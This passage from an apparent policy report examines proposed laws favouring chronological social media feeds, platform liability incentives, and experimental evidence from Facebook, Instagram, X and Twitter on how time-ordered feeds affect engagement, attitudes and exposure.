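| Bill | A platform loses protection or faces liability if it | What stays protected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Algorithm Deterrence Act (2019) | shows posts in "an order other than chronological order", or delays or hinders them | Time order, an order the user asked for, and screening of objectionable material | Lapsed in January 2021 |
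| Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act (2020 and 2021) | ranks or recommends material directly relevant to certain terrorism or civil-rights claims | Sorting "chronologically or reverse chronologically" and other methods obvious to users | Lapsed in January 2023 |
| Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act (2021) | knowingly or recklessly makes a personalised recommendation that contributes to serious injury | Any feed that isn't personalised | Lapsed in January 2023 |
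| Algorithm Accountability Act (2025) | fails to take reasonable care that its recommendation algorithm doesn't cause foreseeable bodily injury or death | Feeds in time order and initial search results | Introduced in November 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |

Only the 2019 bill makes protection depend mainly on time order. It is also the least targeted. It applies to all kinds of claim, and a platform that put the most helpful reply at the top of a discussion would lose protection for that reply. The Dangerous Algorithms bill exempts sorting by time, but also sorting alphabetically, at random, by user ratings, or by views and downloads. TikTok's popularity chart would probably qualify, as it would under Europe's Article 38. The 2021 Malicious Algorithms bill also protects the chart, because the chart doesn't use data about the individual viewer.

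None of the four would require a feed to show only posts from followed accounts, or to show all of those posts, so a time-ordered feed of strangers' posts could probably keep its protection.

### Does the incentive work?

A company will compare the cost of a chronological feed with the cost of liability. Suppose a platform earns €10 billion a year in Europe and expects to lose 5% of that by switching to a chronological feed. It will switch only if ranking costs it more than €500 million a year in damages, legal fees and extra moderation. At the Frankfurt court's maximum of €250,000 per violation, reaching that sum would take 2,000 violations, each of which a claimant would have to prove. One large judgment might be enough to make a small network switch. The rule could push small platforms into chronological feeds while the largest ones keep ranking, roughly the opposite of what most of its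 supporters want.

A platform that keeps ranking posts can instead reduce its risk by removing more of them. Suppose it earns one cent from showing a post, and an illegal post costs it €1 on average, since most lead to no claim and a few lead to expensive ones. It then loses money, on average, by showing any post with more than a 1% chance of being illegal. If it removes 1,000 posts that each carry a 2% risk, about 980 of them are lawful. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* describes the same choice between aggressive automated moderation and significant legal risk. Schmon's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), written for the EFF, warns that the *Coyote* ruling could damage freedom of expression.

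This worry is more serious for political speech than for scam advertising, where platforms may currently remove too little. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained and Baneke and colleagues cite, Meta projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, some $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and illegal goods. It removed a suspected scam ad only when its system estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026) proposes keeping liability tied to knowledge and concentrating enforcement on the fraudsters. That assigns blame fairly, but Finanzfluss had been reporting fakes for months to a company that knew about them, and the fakes kept coming back.

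Liability also applies only to content or conduct for which somebody can sue. Most of the provocative posts Haugen complained about are lawful. A platform can promote them without risking a claim, so the rule gives it little reason to stop.

Under a liability rule, judges also have to decide what counts as chronological, including how to treat reposts, spam filters and missing posts. An ordering rule can settle these points in advance, but judges would settle them one dispute at a time, and courts in 27 EU countries may disagree. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act helps with one of these points, because a platform doesn't lose its protection from liability merely by looking for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. But it doesn't settle whether a platform may hide lawful spam or merge ten reposts into one.

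X's Following tab would be a difficult case because users can sort it by "Popular" or "Most recent". If protection depends on the setting, a fake advertisement posted by an ordinary account could be protected when one follower sees it but not when another does. Someone in Kehl's position would then need X's records to tell which views to claim for.

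## Experiments that gave users chronological feeds

Ordering rules and liability rules that favour time order rest on the idea that chronological feeds would be better for users or for public debate. Researchers and platforms have tested parts of that idea by moving real users to chronological feeds for periods of ten days to several years. People generally used the app less and saw a different mix of posts. In studies that also measured political attitudes, leaving a ranked feed had no detectable effect on those attitudes.

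### The 2020 election study

The best-known experiment ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess of Princeton led it with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford, and the team published the results in *Science* in July 2023. Meta's researchers took part. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and couldn't censor findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

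About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that they came from a larger pool of volunteers who had accepted an invitation in their feeds and answered five surveys between August and December. For three months, nearly 7,200 of the Facebook users and 8,800 of the Instagram users saw the newest posts first, according to a Wired report that Platformer quoted. The rest kept their ranked feeds.

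The chronological feed substantially reduced the time participants spent on the platforms. The research team's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that Facebook participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Both groups were therefore unusually heavy users, but the chronological group spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). This is close to the 20% fall that Cunningham and colleagues report for Facebook. On Instagram the fall was 10%.

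The mix of posts changed too, and not all in one direction.

| Type of post | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with time order | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative to small starting shares. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to about 4.4% of the feed. People also spent a fifth less time there. If they saw a fifth fewer posts as a result, each person saw about 35% more untrustworthy posts and less than half as many uncivil ones.

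The results on like-minded sources are harder to interpret. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed more posts from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. But Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points to the original study's supplementary material, where the chronological feed also showed people more political content from like-minded sources than the ranked feed did. Both findings can be true because most posts in a Facebook feed aren't political. The feed as a whole can become more moderate while the extra political posts come largely from the user's own side.

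The chronological feed had no detectable effect on what people thought. The surveys measured, among other things, issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarisation (how much they dislike the other party's supporters) and political knowledge. Pan concluded that the chronological feed "is no silver bullet". Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the wider project, said they did not know why attitudes stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, people may have got their political information elsewhere, or the platforms may already have influenced them over the years. Malhotra also cautioned that the result doesn't rule out that social media created polarisation in the past.

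The surveys may also have been too general to detect an effect. According to Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, an internal Facebook study with a larger sample found that even big changes to ranking had no measurable effect on wellbeing or on how meaningful people found their time. The researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead.

Attitudes can change within weeks, however. The Decoder reported that during the 2024 election campaign, researchers reranked posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 American X users, and this changed how users felt about the opposing party. That experiment targeted hostile posts directly, whereas chronological order on Facebook reduced uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and those changes may have offset each other.

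### Facebook's emergency ranking changes

During the experiment, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which changed the ranked feed used as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the *Science* paper hadn't reported these changes, and argued that readers might therefore credit Facebook's ordinary ranking with limiting misinformation.

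In a separate set of Meta data on views of news links, untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so 51 of its 91 days were within that period.

If the emergency measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share without them would have been about 3.4% (2.6% ÷ 0.76). By this rough estimate, the chronological feed's 4.4% would still be higher, but by 28% instead of 69%.

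On these figures, correcting for the measures would shrink the finding but not reverse it. The correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, or larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also measured untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while the original study counted every post by an account with two or more reports for untrustworthy content.

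The original authors had acknowledged that their results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". That answers part of the objection, since the study's findings shouldn't be applied to every ranked feed, but it doesn't explain why the paper didn't mention a change to the comparison group. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of an exchange with two academics from the election project, argues that this omission and the project's reliance on Meta's own classifiers raise fundamental questions about the data.

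A lawmaker should therefore treat the study as a comparison between a chronological feed and a ranked feed that Facebook had temporarily made safer. Bagchi and colleagues note that employees later claimed the company withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth, so the ranked feed that a law would replace may be worse than the one in the trial. If the safeguards also made that feed less divisive, the study may have underestimated how much leaving an ordinary ranked feed affects attitudes.

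### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the For You tab and the Following tab, which was still chronological. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used that choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the tabs, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

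Before the experiment, 24% of participants (1,206 people) used the chronological Following tab and the other 3,759 used For You, so the researchers could test changes in both directions. Within each group, they compared the people who had to switch tabs with those who stayed.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
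| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policy and current news, conservative direction | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No effect | No effect |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched to For You were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological tab to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed.

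Switching ranking off didn't produce the opposite shift. Attitudes barely changed in the group that switched it off, which was three times the size of the other group, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. The researchers attribute the difference to For You changing whom people follow. Participants who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, and people who leave For You keep following the accounts they found there.

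After the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues reconstructed what each person's chronological tab would contain. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had switched to For You than for people who had stayed on Following. A rule that limits the feed to followed accounts therefore does not undo a ranked feed's earlier influence on whom people follow.

This explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological tab may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control. The evidence that people stayed on their assigned tab came mainly from self-reports, in which about 85% said they mostly or always did.

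The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time order, because For You both reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. A feed of followed accounts ranked by predicted engagement, which X's Following tab now shows by default, might have had quite different effects.

A result from one company doesn't carry over to another. Chronological order increased the share of political posts on Facebook but lowered it on X, from about 50% to 47%, because X's For You feed was promoting political posts. A law requiring chronological feeds could therefore have opposite effects on the two platforms.

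### The platforms' own long comparisons

Platforms have run longer tests than academics can, and several keep groups of users on chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the app and came back less often, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the difference remained after months or years.

Published figures on how chronological feeds affect use vary widely. In a 2018 test, Facebook users with a partly chronological feed spent 3% less time on Facebook after ten days, and their time on it was still falling when the test ended. Twitter put some users on a chronological feed in 2016 and kept them on it. Years later, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

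These numbers and the falls of 10% and 20% in the 2020 study are consistent with an effect that grows steadily with time, but they can't establish that trend because they come from different apps and measure different things. Only the 2018 figures show the same users' behaviour changing as the test went on.

The rate of "marginally abusive" posts was also about 8% higher for Twitter's comparison group than for other users. If that rate is a share of posts viewed, the group still saw about a third fewer such posts in total, because it viewed only 62% as many posts overall (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). Supporters of chronological feeds could then accurately cite the lower total, and opponents the higher share.

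Twitter and Facebook had both built quality scores into their ranking by then, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest this is one reason chronological feeds looked worse on low-quality content. Other evidence they review links high engagement with low quality. The comparisons therefore show that a platform's complete system, including its quality scores, can do better on abuse and misinformation than a feed sorted mostly by time. They don't show that ranking by engagement alone reduces either.

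### A random feed, and what is known about wellbeing

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment run with a TikTok-like app in India that has about 200 million users. For two million of them, the app replaced the personalised feed with posts picked at random rather than in time order, while six million others kept the usual feed.

Over a month, the time people spent on the app fell by 35%. They viewed only 14% fewer posts, which suggests they skipped through them faster. They also saw 27% fewer toxic posts on average, meaning posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. But while people who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw about half as many, those who had seen the fewest went from 10 a month to 13, because the algorithm had been keeping some of these posts out of their feeds.

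Users also worked around the change. They became 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they saw, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. Kalra's survey found no change in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a shift as small as five percentage points.

The feed in this trial resembles TikTok's popularity chart more than a feed of followed accounts. People on the Indian app typically don't follow one another, so a chronological follow-only feed would have contained little. Unlike participants in the American studies, those in this trial hadn't volunteered, since the app's terms of service covered their consent. This makes the results more likely to hold for ordinary users.

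There is little evidence on how chronological feeds affect wellbeing. The X experiment found no significant change in either direction, but its questions about life satisfaction may have been too general to detect the effect of a different feed. Its participants were about 50 years old on average, and the chronological group in the 2020 study consisted of adults, so neither result can safely be applied to the teenagers covered by the New York and California laws.

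EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes a British government trial that tested restrictions on teenagers' social media use, so an improvement in health can't be attributed to chronological ordering. A useful trial for lawmakers would give some teenagers a chronological feed, leave their access otherwise unchanged, and survey them about sleep and specific bad experiences as well as general happiness.

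### Why a law could have different effects

A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand people may not show what would happen under a law that could change everyone's, because people on a social network affect each other. Randomised trials typically assume that moving one person to a new feed doesn't affect anyone else in the study. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that social media easily violates the assumptions behind such trials, especially when the question concerns a whole society.

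Posting shows how this can fail. If a participant posts less after switching, their friends have slightly less to read, but the participant's own feed stays full because the friends haven't switched. Under a law, everyone's friends would switch too. Suppose a chronological feed directly reduces each person's use by 20%, their posting falls in proportion, and every 1% fall in friends' posting reduces use by a further 0.3%. If T is the total fall, then

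T = 20% + 0.3 × T, so T = 20% ÷ 0.7, or about 29%.

A trial would show 20% because it measures only the direct effect. The 0.3 is invented, and no experiment described here has measured the true value. But Mosseri said that friends of people with unranked feeds also used Instagram less, which suggests that the value is above zero.

Under a law, posters could also change what they publish, and this may favour time order. Haugen mainly argued that ranking rewards people for provocative posts. The 2020 study switched only 7,200 of Facebook's many millions of users to time order, which gave politicians and publishers no reason to write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) makes this criticism. Because the trials left the incentive in place, they can neither confirm nor refute Haugen's argument. Posters might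 instead respond to a law by publishing more often, which would make chronological feeds worse than those in the trials.

Participants in every trial could still use other apps that ranked their posts. According to the Wired report, users with chronological feeds in the 2020 study were much more likely to move to YouTube and TikTok. If someone spends 20 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 12 more on TikTok, Facebook's data show a drop of 20 minutes, but the person's total time on the two apps falls by only eight. If a law covered both apps, users would have less reason to switch to TikTok. Facebook might then lose less time than it did in the trial, while users' total time on social media might fall further.

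Finally, the people who left ranked feeds in these trials had often used them for years. If X's ranking affects users partly by changing whom they follow, a law requiring chronological feeds would do less for existing users than for someone who joins after it takes effect and builds a follow list without recommendations. Testing this would require assigning new accounts to different feeds on the day they open and tracking them for at least a year.

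Simulations can cover some of these gaps by switching a whole network at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated this for Italian Twitter and found that a chronological feed made audiences less segregated. However, its model keeps the posts by politicians and news outlets unchanged and assumes users view as many posts as before, so it leaves out two of the likely responses to a law.

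### Do people prefer ranked feeds, or struggle to leave them?

People use chronological feeds less than ranked ones, so platforms conclude that people like them less. This reasoning relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Critics reply that a ranked feed can hold people's attention for longer than they want.

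The argument that users prefer ranked feeds depends more on how often they return than on how long they stay. Someone who is already scrolling may find it hard to stop, but opening the app the next morning is a new decision. In the platforms' long comparisons, people with chronological feeds continued to open the app less often for months or years.

Facebook's 2014 test of its "most recent" setting is stronger evidence because it involved people who had asked for a chronological feed. The longer Facebook left their feeds in that order, the less time they spent on them, the less they posted and the less often they returned, according to leaked documents that Platformer describes. The internal report, "Feed ranking is good", concluded that without the algorithm Facebook "would probably be shrinking".

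Still, a return visit isn't always a considered choice. A notification or a habit can bring someone back, and a person who moves to TikTok has exchanged one ranked feed for another, which we would also expect from someone who has trouble with self-control. People may also visit less because a chronological feed lets them see when they have caught up. One of Platformer's readers wrote that they use such feeds to see how much is new and decide how long to spend on it. When they run out of posts, they do something else. Facebook would record that as lower engagement, even though the feed gave the reader what they wanted.

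The best evidence for the self-control explanation comes from cases where people's behaviour differs from their own judgment. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In a 2022 experiment, Twitter users reviewed posts from their ranked timelines and said whether they wanted more of the same type. Their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political posts.

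Another Facebook test shows that short-term use can be a poor guide to what people prefer. The company removed some of the quality scores from one group's ranking, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

But people can regret clickbait without wanting a chronological feed. They might be happier with a ranked feed that demoted it, and Facebook's own test suggests they would stay longer too. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) provides more direct evidence from interviews. Participants liked chronological feeds partly because nobody could manipulate them. However, they had chosen a network built around time order, and some still missed having the most relevant posts at the top.

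None of the experiments measured self-control directly. A researcher could do so by having people use each feed for several weeks and then choose one for the following month. Half of them would be held to their choice, and the other half could switch whenever they liked. If many people chose the chronological feed in advance but those free to switch went back to the ranked one, that would be good evidence of a self-control problem. If most chose the ranked feed in advance, the platforms would be right that users prefer it.

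The answer probably varies from person to person, and it affects each kind of law differently. A ban here means a law that leaves users with no ranked feed.

| Type of law | If people really prefer ranked feeds | If ranked feeds exploit weak self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Serves the minority who want time order and costs others nothing | Helps little, because the tempting feed stays one tap away |
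| Default | Most people switch back, and those who don't notice the setting are worse off | Helps people who would not have switched by themselves, but some will relapse |
| Ban | Takes away something people value | Removes the temptation, though users may move to apps the law doesn't cover |

On present evidence, requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed as an option is the easiest of the three standards to defend, since it does little harm if the platforms are right. Requiring it as the default needs more evidence. The 2014 Facebook test suggests that many people would use the app less if a default kept them on a chronological feed, but the experiments don't establish whether they would be glad of it. Banning ranked feeds requires confidence that most people's use of them is a mistake, and these trials don't come close to showing that.

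An option could be more useful to people with weak self-control if the rule let users lock their choice of feed for a month. Someone who picked the chronological feed then couldn't switch back when they got bored. People who like ranked feeds wouldn't have to use the lock, and the number of people who did use it would be better evidence of demand than minutes spent scrolling.

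## Whose posts are seen when time sets the order

In a chronological feed, accounts appear in proportion to how much they post. An account that publishes a tenth of the posts from everyone a user follows makes up about a tenth of that user's feed. Nobody at the platform sets this weighting, but it has a large effect on whose posts people read.

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts. Five of them post 20 times a day and the other 95 post once, which makes 195 posts a day. The five frequent accounts supply 100 of those, or 51%. The user opens the app once a day and reads the newest 40 posts. If posts arrive evenly around the clock, those 40 cover about 4.9 hours. An account that posts once a day has a 21% chance of appearing among them, while one that posts 20 times a day will appear about four times.

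Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, give the general formulas. If account j publishes λⱼ posts a day, all the followed accounts together publish λ, and the user reads the newest K posts, then

expected posts from account j = K × λⱼ ÷ λ

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − λⱼ ÷ λ)ᴷ

In the example, the second formula gives a frequent account a 99% chance of appearing. It gives a once-a-day account a 19% chance rather than 21%, because the model assumes that posts arrive at random, so an account that averages one post a day sometimes posts twice and sometimes not at all. With either figure, the user's 40 posts come from about 24 accounts, and about 75 accounts that the user chose to follow don't appear that day.

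Real posting rates can be even more lopsided. Hargreaves and colleagues tracked 30 Italian political pages on Facebook for eight weeks around the 2018 election. A few pages published thousands of posts, while most published tens, so a time-ordered feed of all 30 would have consisted mostly of posts from those few. Facebook's ranking had a different bias, showing six test accounts the pages' posts in proportions that didn't match the pages' posting rates and giving the top position to a small subset of the pages.

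Time order gives every account a reason to post more, but the gain disappears if they all do it. If one quiet account in the example went from one post a day to 20, it would appear nearly four times per visit. If all 95 quiet accounts did the same, the followed accounts would publish 2,000 posts a day, and the newest 40 would cover 29 minutes. Each account would then average 0.4 appearances per visit, the same as if all 100 posted once a day.

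The hour of posting matters too. A user who opens the app at 8 p.m. every day sees posts from an account that always posts at 6 p.m. but never from one that always posts at 9 a.m. Time zones make this worse. In December, a reader in London who visits at 8 p.m. sees what an account in Sydney posted between about 2 a.m. and 7 a.m. local time.

Even within one visit, whoever posted last has an advantage. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they built on Bluesky that lists posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never appeared higher than fifth. The feed did not sort posts by appeal, so most of that gap probably comes from their position.

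Posting frequency matters less for people who read to the end of their feed. At five seconds a post, the user in the example could read all 195 posts in about 16 minutes and miss nobody. Frequency matters most for people who follow many accounts and read only a little.

### The spam objection

The technology industry's best-known objection to chronological feeds follows from this arithmetic. In Chamber of Progress' *New anti-algorithm legislation could fill user feeds with spam*, Adam Kovacevich, the industry coalition's head, argued that "chronological feeds reward spam posting rather than quality content". He was opposing California's SB 976, which as passed doesn't require chronological order, but the point applies to any law that does.

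There is some evidence that ranking limits the visibility of frequent posters. Pisani and colleagues fitted their model of Italian Twitter to data from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that doubling an account's posts less than doubled its visibility. In a chronological feed, its visibility would double, at least until others responded.

The objection that chronological feeds reward frequent posting is strongest when a feed includes accounts the user doesn't follow, because whoever posts most is then seen most. In a follow-only feed, strangers can't get onto the screen by posting more, so the "spam" comes from accounts the user chose and can remove. But unfollowing an account also removes the one post in 20 that the reader wanted, and people may hesitate to unfollow a cousin.

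A platform could instead limit how many of each account's posts appear in the feed each day, or group each account's posts into a single entry that the user can open. In the example, these remedies would have the following effects.

| Remedy | Entries competing each day | Share of the newest 40 from the five frequent accounts | Chance of seeing a once-a-day account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 51% | 21% |
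| The user unfollows all five | 95 | 0% | 42% |
| Five posts per account per day | 120 | 21% | 33% |
| One entry per account | 100 | 13% | 37% |

A daily limit conflicts with the completeness clause unless the rule lists it as a reason to leave posts out. It would also need exceptions, since a fire service may need to post 20 times in one afternoon. Folding an account's posts together keeps them all available, but it breaks strict time order because the morning posts move up with the latest one. Frequent posters would also stay near the top, since their latest post is nearly always recent.

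Giving every account equal space isn't obviously fairer than ordering posts by time. Hargreaves and colleagues note that equal space penalises prolific publishers more than scaling everyone's posts down by the same factor. A newspaper that publishes 20 stories has a reasonable claim to more space than someone who posts one holiday photo.

Users can also choose a remedy themselves if the network allows it. Greenwood and Garg mention a popular Bluesky feed called "Quiet Posters", which prioritizes people who don't post much. A law could permit such feeds as long as the user, not the provider, picks them.

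### How people find new creators

Follow-only feeds make it harder for new creators to reach people who haven't heard of them. For *Auditing political exposure bias* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X for six weeks during the 2024 US election campaign. About half the posts in the test accounts' For You timelines came from accounts they didn't follow. A source clause would remove those posts, except any reposted by accounts they did follow.

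Reposts can show users many accounts they don't follow, even in a time-ordered feed. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analysed American Twitter users' feeds from February 2023. The time-ordered feeds included 7,400 accounts that users followed and 4,800 that they didn't. The unfollowed accounts appeared because someone the user followed had reposted them.

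How far a post spreads this way depends heavily on the share of viewers who repost it. Suppose a new creator has 200 followers who all read like the user in the example, so about 41 of them see a given post. If 1% of viewers repost it, each to another 200 such followers, and these audiences don't overlap, the post ends up with about 70 views. If 2% repost it, it gets about 230. Above roughly 2.4%, each round of reposts reaches more people than the last, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new readers.

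Provoking readers can therefore still increase a post's reach in a chronological feed, because those who repost it put it at the top of their followers' feeds. This weakens but doesn't defeat Haugen's argument about incentives, since a post that provokes only clicks and angry comments gains no reach.

Recommendations don't necessarily favour newcomers either. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of Twitter in which the top 1% of users received almost 80% of all views. The researchers named posts recommended from outside people's networks as a possible cause. A ranked feed gives an unknown creator a small chance of reaching millions, while growth on a follow-only feed is slower and comes through reposts, search and word of mouth. Creators who want to grow faster could buy advertising.

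### Equality of attention

Whether time order makes a feed more diverse depends on what "diverse" means. It can mean that attention is spread evenly among posters, or that a feed draws on many sources, includes opposing viewpoints or covers many topics. A change that improves one of these can make another worse.

Most of the evidence comes from audits of Twitter as it was in 2023 or earlier. X has since rebuilt its ranking, so the results for ranked feeds apply only to the old system. The results for chronological feeds are less dated because sorting by time has not changed, although users now follow different accounts.

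Time order does best in how it distributes attention among accounts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues collected two feeds at the same moment from each of 806 American Twitter users, the ranked feed and a list of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Efstratiou and colleagues took 376 of these users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and compared which accounts reached them.

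| Measure | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Users shown Elon Musk's account | 94 | 179 |
| Centralisation (0 if all accounts reach equally many users, 1 if reach is as concentrated as possible) | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Partisan sorting (higher if users on the same side see the same accounts) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Different accounts shown | 22,900 | 11,800 |

The chronological data contained more posts, which explains at least part of the difference in the last row. Musk still reached nearly twice as many users through the ranked feed as through the chronological one.

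Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained reach from ranking, as did accounts that posted more material likely to stir conflict. Right-leaning accounts also gained, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for these and other characteristics. These are correlations, so they can't establish why the algorithm favoured an account.

The accounts that lost the most reach under ranking were mostly news organisations and other well-known accounts. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer users and *The New York Times* 33 fewer. Time order gave more room to established publishers, which have large followings and post around the clock. It spread attention more evenly than a feed dominated by one man, but still very unevenly.

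An earlier audit, *Auditing algorithmic bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021), points the same way. It used test accounts to compare the timelines and found that ranking made users' exposure to the accounts they followed more unequal. It had only eight test accounts, according to *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network of 500 users who could post, repost and follow each other. An AI language model played each user from a profile based on an American election survey. In the standard version, users saw five posts from accounts they followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers. The researchers then put the strangers' posts in time order.

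When posts appeared in time order, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Time order broke a loop in which popular posts got more exposure and so became more popular.

Strangers' posts still filled half of each screen in the simulation, so it doesn't represent a follow-only feed. It also picked users at random to act, and each got only about 20 turns in total, so no account posted 20 times as often as its neighbours. The simulation therefore probably overstates how evenly a real chronological feed would spread attention.

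### Variety of sources

The evidence is mixed on how many sources one person sees. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, found that Twitter's ranking showed test accounts a wider range of accounts and outside websites than time order did, but far fewer links. Each test account copied a real user's follow list and recorded the first 50 posts of both timelines twice a day for a month, according to *How we Audited Twitter’s Timeline Curation Algorithm* in Towards Data Science.

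This is consistent with the audit by Bartley and colleagues. A ranked feed can show more accounts by adding strangers, while still showing some followed accounts far more than others. The posting-frequency calculation suggests another reason a ranked feed might show more accounts. In that example, the newest 40 posts come from only about 24 accounts because frequent posters take several places each. A ranked feed that limited repeats could easily include more accounts.

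Pisani and colleagues found the opposite in their simulation, using a measure of how evenly people spread their retweets. They studied several thousand active Italian users and the 75 to 90 politicians and news outlets those users retweeted. To represent a chronological feed, they assumed each user saw posts only from the politicians and outlets that user had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each posted.

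With everyone on the chronological feed, the effective number of politicians and outlets that held a user's attention rose by about one, or 0.012 of the total. The model tends to understate differences on this measure, so the true gain might be nearly twice as large. People also retweeted 1.5 fewer posts a month on average.

The result depends on the ranked feed used for comparison, which favours accounts that similar users retweet. Because the simulated users retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, the simulation shows that time order can spread attention more evenly among familiar sources, but it can't show what users lose when recommendations stop bringing in unfamiliar ones.

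### Variety of viewpoints

Chronological feeds tend to show people more content from their own political side. In late 2023, Wang and colleagues used a browser extension to show 243 Twitter users the ranked timeline for one week and the chronological timeline for another, in random order. The chronological timeline contained more news, but from outlets that were more like-minded, more extreme and slightly less reliable. The researchers had predicted the opposite for all three traits.

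The partisan sorting that Efstratiou and colleagues measured fits this result, partly because ranking showed Musk and a few other right-leaning accounts to nearly everyone. Democrats saw right-leaning accounts about twice as often as their follow lists would predict. This exposed them to the other side, but accounts that stir up conflict may not be the best way to learn about it.

One argument for time order is that the posts users see are less angry and hostile. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate the first ten posts from their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked posts, by 0.17. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and their reactions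 to individual posts may not last.

These findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues rated the outlets that posts linked to, whereas Milli and colleagues rated the posts themselves. Twitter's ranking showed people both news from more moderate outlets and angrier posts. A lawmaker who wants "more diverse viewpoints" would have to decide whether the outlets or the posts matter more.

Ranking also changed which politicians reached an audience. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted how many people saw posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. It used a comparison group that Twitter had long kept on a chronological feed, which included nearly two million daily active accounts. An amplification of 0% meant that a party reached the same proportion of users on the ranked and chronological feeds, and 100%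 meant that ranking doubled its reach.

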